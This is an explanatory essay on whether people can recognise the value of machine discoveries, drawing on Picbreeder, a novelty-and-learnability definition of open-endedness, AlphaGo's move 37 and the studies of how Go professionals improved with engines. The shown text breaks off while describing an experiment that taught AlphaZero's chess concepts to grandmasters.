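# Can people recognize the value of machine discoveries they do not yet understand?

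## Human judges in open-ended search

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. The screen showed fifteen pictures, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and the software made random changes to the parents to produce the next fifteen. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist who had helped to build the site, was breeding from a picture that resembled an alien's face. He wanted more alien faces but got a car, because the eyes had moved down until they looked like wheels.

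Nobody had asked for a car, and nothing in the software represented one. The car survived because a person saw it on the screen and thought it was worth keeping, and he could see its value because he already knew what cars look like. Machines now produce moves, proofs and designs unlike anything people have seen before. Can people recognise which of these are valuable before they understand them, or even if they never do?

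### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder is a small example of open-ended search, a process that keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. Biological evolution is the standard large example. Anything such a process produces, whether a picture, a proof or a theory, is called an artifact. An engineer who wants a lighter bridge can compare designs by weight and discard the heavy ones, but an open-ended search has no such measure, so someone or something has to decide which artifacts to keep and build on. A person who makes that decision is called a human arbiter.

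Visitors to the website Picbreeder judged the pictures it generated. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2008) presented the site as a way for people to evolve pictures together, whatever their talent. Each picture is generated by a small network of mathematical functions, which takes in each point's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Bell curves in the network produce symmetrical shapes, and sine waves produce stripes and other repeating patterns. In each generation, the software randomly alters the connections and sometimes adds a new function, so pictures can grow more intricate over time. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and anyone else could then breed new pictures from them, a step called branching.

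Visitors' choices mattered because almost all possible pictures are worthless. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), the longer journal account of the project, cites a count of about 10 to the power of 1.4 million possible colour images of 500 by 400 pixels, nearly all of which look like static. Drawing with functions removes the static, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the vast majority of what remains as uninterpretable blobs. As a control, Secretan's group had the software breed pictures using random picks instead of visitors' choices, for about as many generations as real Picbreeder pictures had taken. The results had structure but looked like nothing in particular, while visitors using the same software got faces, fish, landscapes and planets.

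By August 2010 Picbreeder held over 7,500 published pictures. A breeding session lasted about 20 generations on average, but the average picture had about 151 generations behind it, because users had branched 88.1% of pictures from earlier ones. The human judgement in Picbreeder was largely the taste of a few enthusiasts. The site had received over 85,000 visits, but only about 500 people had registered, and the ten most productive users published more than half of the top-rated pictures.

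### Stepping stones

A stepping stone is an artifact whose main worth is that something better can later be built from it. Picbreeder's best-known example is a picture called the Skull. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, traced its ancestry over 74 generations and found shapes that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, none of which resembles a skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that people kept these shapes because they liked them as they were.

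Visitors' ratings of each other's pictures fit this account, though not perfectly. Secretan and colleagues found that top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for pictures in general, so a high rating gave some indication that a picture would lead to other top-rated ones. But most top-rated pictures did not have top-rated parents, so if the site had kept only top-rated pictures, it would have deleted the parents of most later ones.

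Woolley and Stanley then tested what happens when a search selects stepping stones by their likeness to a goal. They chose six targets from pictures that visitors had already bred. They kept the software and settings the same wherever possible, but had a program choose the parents by how closely they matched the target. The search reached the simpler pictures with needlessly large networks and failed to reach the more complex ones. The crescent looks little like a skull, so a program that rewards likeness to a skull discards it.

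*The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of lecture slides by Stanley, concludes from this that "You can only find things by not looking for them." That is too strong. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that later researchers did reproduce Picbreeder pictures as targets, by fixing the shape of the network beforehand and adjusting its connections step by step. This only works if the picture already exists. For things nobody has yet imagined, a weaker claim still seems right: likeness to a goal is a poor guide to which early steps to keep.

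This makes the judge's job easier than it sounds. Whoever kept the crescent only had to find it appealing and leave it where others could use it, without foreseeing the skull. But pictures are among the easiest material for such an experiment. Secretan and colleagues chose them partly because people appreciate them intuitively. People may need training to appreciate a step in a long proof, which they don't need to see a crescent.

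### Machines in the arbiter's place

Human judgement might be a bottleneck, and one alternative is to let a machine choose. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the visitors with vision-language models, AI systems that take in images as well as text. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked parents, published pictures, rated them and branched from one another's work. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the models were given no goal beyond a short description of the site.

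The models produced recognisable things. The team scored how well the closest pictures in each archive matched the names of 1,824 common objects. The human archive scored 0.089, the models 0.087, and a version with random choices 0.080. For visual variety, the human archive scored 0.681, while the models scored 0.614, about the same as random choice at 0.612. The models tended to publish the same picture repeatedly with small changes.

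The models' pictures became more varied when Earle and colleagues gave the models a thousand different personalities to act out. The models then matched the human archive on variety of subject matter, 0.734 against 0.730. But when the researchers looked at the archives from runs with many personalities, they found that 10 to 20% of the pictures were busy, mostly grey patterns they could not interpret. They suspect these patterns artificially raised the scores.

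The comparison favors the human archive, because the team designed its measures to capture what they admired in it. The result also depends on the model, since the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than 2.5 Pro. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a general-purpose model already has whatever ability the Picbreeder regulars had, but it does not prove that machines are bad judges.

### Novelty and learnability

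*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, offers a definition based on prediction, which is more precise than "new and interesting". A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and an observer, who may be a person, an animal or a machine, tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The prediction loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the observer's prediction of artifact number T is when they have seen only the first t artifacts, and E denotes the average over whatever is random in the artifacts.

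The system has novelty for this observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at any moment, every artifact produced after that will eventually be followed by one that is harder for the observer to predict.

The system has learnability for this observer if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system's artifacts are learnable if an observer predicts each one better after seeing more of its predecessors. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer exactly when its artifacts are both learnable and novel to that observer.

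Neither novelty nor learnability is enough on its own. An observer watching a television that shows only static soon learns what static is like. Each new frame is still unpredictable dot by dot, but the static isn't novel in the required sense because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone instead keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated channels, every switch can bring a surprise, but the sequence isn't learnable because the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next one.

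Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer as much as on the system. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs one aircraft after another. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs surprising and learns from them. It is not open-ended for a mouse, because the designs are new to the mouse but no number of them will teach it aerodynamics. Nor is it open-ended for an alien with vast knowledge of flight, who can analyse every design but is surprised by none.

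Neither formula has a term for interest. Hughes and colleagues account for interestingness through the observer's choice of loss, which determines the features of an artifact that the observer tries to predict. A student reading research papers cares about a new method but not the typeface, so an error in predicting the typeface adds nothing to the student's loss. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise they could ignore what the system produces, invent their own artifacts and use those to call the system open-ended.

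This is neat, but an arbiter still has to decide what counts as interesting when choosing the loss. Hughes and colleagues seem well aware of this problem. They warn that in a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins, an open-ended system might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins, and they list steering it towards useful ones as an unsolved problem.

### One system, two observers

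One of their examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. They suggest that an average player would eventually stop learning from it because its style becomes too strange to copy, while an expert could still follow. The invented numbers below illustrate this in the formulas. The three artifacts are successive versions of such a program, and the observers try to predict how each will play.

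| Invented losses | Expert | Average player |
|---|---|---|
| Second version, having seen the first: ℓ(1, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Third version, having seen only the first: ℓ(1, 3) | 5 | 8 |
| Third version, having seen the first and second: ℓ(2, 3) | 3 | 8 |

For both observers the third version is harder to predict than the second when they have seen only the first. The expert's loss rises from 2 to 5 and the average player's from 4 to 8, which is what novelty requires. The difference appears once they have studied the second version. The expert's loss on the third falls from 5 to 3. The average player's stays at 8: the second version taught them nothing that helps with the third. Over these three artifacts the system is learnable for the expert and not for the average player. (Three artifacts can only illustrate the definition, since novelty needs a harder one to come every time.)

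The inequality for learnability is strict, so a single step that teaches the observer nothing violates it. Hughes and colleagues mention a looser version, which requires only that more history be unlikely to worsen the observer's predictions. They also point out that a system can stop being learnable for an observer. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. In their view, human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress what they know into a form their collective memory can hold.

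### Correct, effective, understood, worth building on

Picbreeder's visitors only had to decide whether a picture was worth breeding from. A picture of a crescent cannot be false, and it does not have to work. For most other artifacts, "people recognised its value" can mean at least four different things, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

The artifact may be correct, as a proof is when every step follows, or it may perform well, as a Go move does when it helps to win the game. Both properties can often be checked by an external test, one that doesn't require anyone to understand the artifact. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and it will pass a valid proof that no person has read. The result of a game is also an external test. Move 37, which DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo played against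 the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, counted towards the win whether or not anyone could explain it.

Understanding is a property of the observer. Someone who understands an artifact can explain why it works and adapt it to a new case. Learnability is the part of the definition closest to understanding, but it corresponds only loosely, because people can get better at predicting something without being able to explain it. Astronomers predicted eclipses from tables of past ones long before they had a theory of gravity.

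The one judgement an open-ended search cannot do without is whether an artifact is worth building on. This is a bet about descendants that do not exist yet, so no external test can settle it at the time. A theorem can be correct and fully understood and still lead nowhere. The doughnut image was unremarkable as a picture, but it was very valuable because the Skull descended from it.

Novelty and learnability both concern prediction, and neither formula includes truth or usefulness. A machine that printed false theorems forever could in principle meet both criteria, provided that the theorems grew more surprising and followed a pattern its readers could learn.

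### Two senses of "beyond"

The claim that a machine's discovery is "beyond" humans also has two meanings. An artifact is beyond human discovery if people would be very unlikely to find it unaided, and beyond human understanding if they cannot learn to understand it even with teaching and time. The first condition is far easier to meet. Finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number is hopeless by hand, but once a computer has found them, anyone patient enough can multiply them and check.

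Hughes and colleagues describe Go strategies that beat programs built on AlphaZero's design. A machine search for weaknesses found them. People had no reason to look for these strategies during centuries of play, though the strategies are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

Something is beyond a learner's understanding if no amount of teaching would help them understand it. This is clearly true of the mouse in front of the aircraft designs, but much less clear for the average player in the table. A loss that stays at 8 after one more example shows only that this example, presented in this way, did not help. The loss might fall with a good teacher and a few months. It is therefore hard to establish from one person's failure to follow that something is beyond human understanding.

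The objection to human judges is that people cannot recognize the value of an artifact beyond their understanding, so they will not keep it or build on it. An open-ended search that depends on their choices would therefore stop when its products became superhuman.

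## AlphaGo's move 37 and its reception by Go players

AlphaGo's move 37 is a good first test of the objection because Go players have had ten years to judge it. AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. The move looked wrong to people who knew the game well, and the program gave no reasons for it. If the objection holds, professionals should have dismissed the move and gone on playing as before.

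### Why the fifth line looked wrong

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. Stones never move, but a player can capture them by surrounding them completely. There are 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), so nobody can calculate very far ahead from an empty board. Players therefore rely on shapes and rules of thumb that earlier generations found to work.

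Many of these rules concern a stone's height, its distance in lines from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line is good at securing territory along the side because the opponent has little room underneath it. A stone on the fourth line secures less territory but has more influence over the centre. The website *Move 37* gives the traditional view that the fifth line is too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence.

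Move 37 was a shoulder hit, in which a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. The defender gets territory along the edge, and the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line, where it gives away little territory. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, which offered Lee an extra row of points along the side, and players usually consider that too much to give away.

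### Game two

AlphaGo had won the first game the day before. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that the live commentators were unsure who was ahead almost until Lee resigned. One of them, Michael Redmond, the only Westerner to reach the top professional rank of 9 dan, was still calling the game "very close" towards the end. DeepMind's engineers, who could see the program's own estimate, were already fairly sure of winning.

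Nearly an hour into the second game, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played move 37 in a largely open area on the right. One of the two English-language commentators, a very strong player, called it "a very surprising move". The other chuckled and said, "I thought it was a mistake."

Accounts differ over who said this. Google's page on the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, lists Redmond alongside Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. If the strong player spoke first, he was presumably Redmond, and Garlock made the remark about a mistake. But *Move 37* credits the remark to Redmond, and Google DeepMind (2026) attributes the thought to "professional commentators". The attribution matters because a magazine editor's quip is much weaker evidence that experts rejected the move than a 9-dan professional's verdict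 would be.

"Mistake" may also have meant an error in the display rather than a bad move. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator checking his screens for an error as he said, "I think we're seeing an original move". A participant in an online discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, remembers Redmond automatically moving the stone to where he "knew" it should be. Both accounts fit a commentator who doubted his display. People may have sharpened the story over years of retelling, and *Just what are we doing when we're describing AI?* (Mair, Brooker and colleagues, 2021) examines the layers of commentary that have built up around the move.

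Fan Hui, the three-time European champion, also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he began calling it beautiful. Fan was not a neutral witness, since he had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 the previous October and had advised DeepMind's team ever since. But playing the program again and again over those five months had also trained him, and his world ranking rose from 633rd into the 300s. He had seen more of AlphaGo's earlier play than almost anyone, so his quick understanding of the move is roughly what one would expect from learnability.

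Lee left the match room, then returned and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won about three hours after playing the move. Lee told reporters that he had never felt ahead and that the program had played a nearly perfect game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as later saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities until this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

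### One in ten thousand

AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make move 37, as *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* and Fan Hui both explain. Nearly every account of the move includes this figure, but some give it as the move's chance of winning. Google DeepMind's looser wording, "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", is easy to misread that way.

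AlphaGo could make such an estimate because DeepMind had started by training it on thousands of expert games. It has two neural networks. The policy network proposes moves, and had learned from the expert games which moves people tend to choose. The value network predicts who will win from a given position. AlphaGo combines both networks with a search through possible continuations. In this case the search favoured a move that, based on the human games, a person was very unlikely to choose.

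So the figure measures how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was. A pointless stone in the corner might have scored just as low. The figure also does not show that humans could not have found the move, because Google DeepMind gives the same odds for move 78 of game four, which Lee played and which helped him win his only game of the match.

### What the win could show

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, points out in Google Arts & Culture's account that anyone can play an original Go move by placing a stone at random. He considers a move creative only if it is also effective. For most people, the evidence that move 37 was effective was AlphaGo's win.

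AlphaGo's win in this game is good evidence about the program but rather indirect evidence about the move, because the result depends on the whole game. AlphaGo won four games out of five, so it might well have won this one with an ordinary move at the same point. It also won game five despite what Google's match page says looked like a mistake at move 48. Isolating the effect of move 37 would require comparing it with the best alternative in the same position. Hassabis calls the move critical and Google DeepMind calls it pivotal, but neither gives a figure for that comparison. The high opinion of the move rests partly on expert judgement, including the observation that the stone proved useful about a hundred moves later.

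Still, the experts did not have to take much on trust. People had invented Go and decided what counts as winning long before any machine played it, and the experts soon saw whether the move worked. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe a similar episode in chess, from the program Deep Fritz's 2006 match against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Commentators ridiculed one of the program's rook manoeuvres as the work of a weak player, then saw it lead to a winning attack.

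AlphaGo would have kept playing even if every commentator in Seoul had condemned move 37, whereas a human arbiter who condemns an artifact may prevent its adoption. The professionals' later behaviour is therefore more informative than anyone's reaction on the day, because each of them was free to ignore what AlphaGo had played.

### Professionals and the free engines

In January 2016, after Fan's defeat became public, Toby Manning of the British Go Association predicted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that players would want to get the software and use it to find their mistakes. Players had to wait, because DeepMind published a paper about AlphaGo but did not release the program. With an update in February 2017, Leela became the first free engine stronger than the best humans. Leela Zero followed in October.

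Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured what happened next. They took 24,973 major professional games from 2015 to 2019, with 1,241 players, and had Leela Zero evaluate the first thirty moves of each. That came to 749,190 moves and about three months of computing. Tournaments ban engines during play, so any improvement had to come from what players had learned beforehand. Each player makes 15 of the first thirty moves, and the measure of quality is

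move quality = (1/15) × Σ [p(player's move) − p(engine's move)],

where p is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning after a move, and the sum runs over those 15 moves. A player who always chose the engine's favourite would score zero. Before February 2017 the professionals' moves cost them 2.47 percentage points each on average. Afterwards the loss shrank by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Players had been improving slowly anyway, but the improvement per quarter became about seventeen times faster.

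This is somewhat circular, because an engine sets the standard and "better" means closer to what the engine would play. But the standard is strong. Go players, like chess players, have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings can be used to estimate each one's chance of winning. Beheim notes that no human has passed 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games, reached 5,185. A human rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

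Choi and colleagues also found evidence in game results, which do not depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. Players under 27 improved more than older players, and their winning rate against them rose from 53.1% before the engines to 58.5% after. Adjusting for other differences between the players reduced the gain to about 2.4 percentage points.

The study has no clean control group, because every professional could download the engine and nobody recorded who used it, so Choi and colleagues relied on several comparisons. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was high, improved more than players in Japan. Crazy Stone, an earlier program released in 2015 and far weaker than the professionals, had no visible effect on their play, so having a machine to practise against was apparently not enough to improve it.

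South Korean conscription allows a sharper comparison between Go players with and without access to an engine. Men there, including professional Go players, serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. During service they live on base, get short leave every other month, and have neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used 1.3 million moves from Korean professional games between 2014 and 2020 to compare players in service with the rest. For each player and month, they averaged the gap between the player's moves and those of the engine Leela Zero over the player's first 50 moves of a game. After Leela Zero's release, the gap narrowed for players with access but stayed roughly flat for the soldiers, whose gap changed significantly in only one month.

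The soldiers' results are weaker evidence than they seem. They could play in at most one tournament a month, so their averages are noisy, which alone could hide an improvement. They had also lost their study partners and most of their practice, which might have held them back with or without engines.

The timing among players with access is more informative. Between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and Leela Zero's release in October 2017, Korean professionals studied and discussed AlphaGo's moves, but their own moves barely improved. This conflicts slightly with the gains that Choi and colleagues date from February 2017. But their estimates start small, at about 0.22 points in the first quarter, and then grow, so the two studies differ only slightly.

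Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the machine's reasoning, and not from its moves alone. But Leela Zero displayed only its candidate moves, a winning chance for each, and a likely continuation, without explaining why a move was good. Players can also use an engine to analyze any position, including those from their own losses, which they cannot do with a collection of AlphaGo's games. The Korean data do not show how much of the benefit came from seeing the numbers and how much from being able to choose the positions. Either way, admiring moves like move 37 did not by itself make professionals much better at Go.

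### Four centuries of openings

If machines had overturned human ideas about Go, we would expect an abrupt change in how people open their games. Beheim looked for one in 118,348 professional and other high-level games played between 1600 and 2024, excluding any that involved a machine. The main analysis defines an opening as the first two moves and treats rotations and reflections of the board as the same. People played only 256 different openings, and eight of them account for 90% of games.

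Beheim measured variety by the effective number of openings,

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players use two openings equally often, D is 2. If they use one of them 90% of the time, D falls to about 1.4. A second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares one period with the one before. It is zero when players use the same openings in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions drift apart.

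The divergence jumped in 2018, soon after the free engines arrived, and returned to its level before AlphaGo within a few years. Beheim calls the disruption "modest" and "short-lived". Japanese professionals had changed their openings far more in the early 1930s, without any machine. The divergence is a coarse measure based on only two moves, so it cannot capture a move like move 37. But Beheim also mapped whole openings by the similarity of their first 50 moves, and there too, existing groups have expanded only slightly since 2016 and no new ones have appeared.

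Beheim's preferred explanation is that the machines largely chose the same opening moves as people. The studies of move quality count against the alternative, that people ignored the machines. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and still arrived at openings that professionals already favoured. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of three centuries of human games, in which a similar program's choices matched the human moves more and more often over time. The match rate was rising long before such programs existed, and it rose steeply from 2017.

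This somewhat weakens a remark by Ke Jie, then the world's top player. After losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, he said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go. Gobet and Sala, who quote him, add that AlphaGo Zero beat that version 89–11 a few months later. People plainly had a great deal to learn, but they do not seem to have been very wrong about the first few moves.

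Go players did reverse some of their views, though, and the example they usually mention is the early 3-3 invasion. A stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges, leaves the corner behind it open, and the opponent can take that corner by playing underneath at 3-3. Teachers used to warn against doing this early, because the invader wins a small corner while the defender gets a wall facing the whole open board. A later version of AlphaGo played the invasion early in online games against professionals around New Year 2017, and within a couple of years it had become ordinary. The programs also left out an exchange of moves that players had treated as automatic. Without that exchange, the defender's wall is less solid, so the old objection is much weaker.

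Beheim counted only first and second moves, so his data cannot show the invasion, which comes later in the game, but they do include a related move. When Black starts on a 4-4 point, White can answer at the 3-3 point of the opposite corner. That reply disappeared from the record between 1992 and 2015 and returned in the engine era.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked beyond openings to more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, summarise the result as greater novelty going together with better decisions after the new engines arrived. This is an association, and "novel" here means new to the record of human games. Some of the novel moves may therefore have been copied from an engine, although Beheim reports that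 the researchers see more in the result than blind copying.

In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that neural-network engines had so far made no significant difference to the best of them. Chess professionals had been training with engines at least as strong as themselves since about 2000, so they may have had less to gain.

### Trusting the number

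Professionals changed their play without waiting for full understanding, as they always had. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move in a popular opening. Players took his word over the results. Beheim writes that the move had a respectable record of wins but vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

Professional players now rely on the engine's judgement of a move. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player of 2020, who recalled that professionals used to replay their games together and argue about which move was the error. Since the engines arrived, he says, such discussion has become "almost meaningless", because a drop in the winning probability identifies the error at once. Relying on the engines is a sensible way to recognise value that players cannot see for themselves, and it works because the engines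 have earned their trust by winning, though it means players no longer recognise that value by judging the move themselves.

If Go players had mainly memorised the new play without understanding it, their gains should be largest in the opening, where the same positions recur, and should fade once a game becomes unique. The data roughly fit this pattern. In Choi and colleagues' study, the extra improvement of younger players averaged 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves of a game and 0.050 over the first 180, which leaves only about 0.02 points a move for moves 31 to 180. Shin and colleagues found that the Korean players improved in their first 50 moves, but detected no improvement from the 51st to the 140th.

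Memorising is one explanation. Another, suggested by Choi and colleagues, is that professionals were already better at judging positions later in the game, when fewer possibilities remain, so they had less to learn from the engines there. But in the Korean data the gap between players and the engine was widest at moves 31 to 60, so players still had plenty to learn in the middle of the game. Shin and colleagues suspect that the middle game is too complex, and varies too much between games, for players to carry over much of what they learn from the engine.

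## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

Go professionals mostly had to work out for themselves what to learn from the engines. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to teach players more directly. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas missing from human games, made puzzles out of them, and gave the puzzles to four of the best players in the world. They were looking for machine-only knowledge, which the program uses and people lack, and they count AlphaGo's move 37 as an example from Go. If people can learn such ideas, they can understand at least some of what machines discover first.

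Some players already believed they had learned from AlphaZero. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in June 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style" under its influence. Bilalić and colleagues quote him, though their data showed no significant gain among elite players. A player's impression of his own progress is weak evidence, so a test with right and wrong answers is useful.

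### Concepts as directions in a network

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each layer. Layer 19, one of the two layers the team searched, has 16,384 activations.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". They represent each concept as a direction in one layer of the network, meaning a list of weights, one for each activation in that layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. This method can miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way. An earlier study led by Thomas McGrath, a member of the same team, used similar methods to find familiar human chess concepts in AlphaZero.

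It is harder to find a direction for an idea that nobody has named. The team's solution uses AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations before each move and settles on one. If the chosen line is clearly better than another, there is presumably a reason, and the reason should leave a trace in the activations. So the team looked for the list of weights v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

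where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of an inferior one. The inequality requires the concept's score to be at least as high along the good line as along the bad one. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. (Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula trivially, so a working version needs the good line to win by some margin.)

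Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 4, 1 and 2 after the chosen line and 1, 1 and 3 after the inferior one. A weight of 1 on the first activation and 0 on the others gives the chosen line a score of 4 and the inferior line a score of 1, which meets the condition. Many other sets of weights would too, so the team added comparisons with inferior lines that branch off later. The team reversed the inequality for good plans that work by preventing something.

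The positions came from AlphaZero's own games. The team kept those where two very strong versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one.

Schut and colleagues also looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack. They fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions needed to describe the activations. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games. The same count on the raw input was 728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the grandmasters, so AlphaZero's positions were not themselves more varied. The difference in layer 19 hints at knowledge that only the machine has, but the network learned chess from its own games and may encode them in finer detail.

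### What the two filters removed

Many of the directions found this way were no use for teaching, because they matched something players already knew or applied to only one position. The team therefore tested whether they could teach a concept to a weaker chess network. They collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same direction separated the good line from the bad one. The student was a snapshot of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, the latest one that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

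For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. So the directions captured something that carried over between positions, at least for a network.

The novelty filter asks whether a concept is easier to build from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. Its score is

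min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

Here the hᵢ are the main directions in the activations from human games, the aᵢ are those from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the weights that fit best. Each half of the formula is the error left after rebuilding v as closely as possible. The team kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This measures what grandmasters play, which can differ from what they know, so a plan they understand but rarely get to use would also look new.

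The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the concepts and the novelty filter removed a further 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to the rule for choosing a student, with its 20% limit, and do not report how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn. The figure therefore does not show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable. For instance, a concept might have been removed because every available snapshot already played those positions too well. A concept that a weaker network fails to learn might also be easy for a person, or the other way round.

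The grandmasters were shown only ideas that a student network could learn. The experiment could therefore show that some machine-only ideas are teachable, but it could not provide an estimate of how many are.

### A detour with the bishop

In one of the puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster who saw it put a bishop on e3, which brings a new piece into play and helps to control the centre, as chess textbooks recommend. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead. Black can attack it there by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, where the grandmaster wanted it. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black an extra pawn move.

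But the pawn on h7 was about to help shelter Black's king, and on h6 it leaves a weakness. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black's other knight then moves forward, exposing the queen to attack by a black bishop. Almost anyone would move the queen to safety. In AlphaZero's line, White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and then captures the bishop.

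Players value a queen at nine points and a knight and a bishop at six together, so by the usual count White has made a bad trade. No checkmate follows to justify it, and White simply goes on bringing out pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because Black's king is exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. To choose the detour for this reason, a player has to foresee a queen sacrifice four moves later and notice that it works only because of one small pawn move.

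White also has a more ordinary reason for the detour. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, points out that after the natural move Black can exchange knights and advance the pawn in front of the king's bishop, reaching a good position. The pawn on h6 makes that advance weaker, so White benefits even without a queen sacrifice.

The blogger doubts that the grandmasters lacked any concept here, because strong players know about provoking pawn weaknesses and may have missed the move only because they could not calculate as far as AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues accept that the elements are familiar but say AlphaZero combines them in a new way. They have some trouble describing the combination. Another puzzle for the same concept has a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and they acknowledge that the link between the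 two positions is not obvious.

If the blogger is right, the study found less knowledge unique to machines than it claims. But that would be fairly encouraging about people's ability to judge machine discoveries. People would be unable to find moves like this one, at least during a game, but any strong player could understand them after seeing the continuation.

### The test with four grandmasters

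The 2025 paper does not name the players but describes them as current and former holders of world championship titles, from the top 0.004% of ranked players. In an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already written papers about AlphaZero with three of the researchers.

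Each player worked at home on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first spent about two hours on puzzles, four for each concept, to measure how well they did without help. Next, they had about an hour to study AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles. They then had another two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson. The players were not told what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept, so they had to find the common idea themselves.

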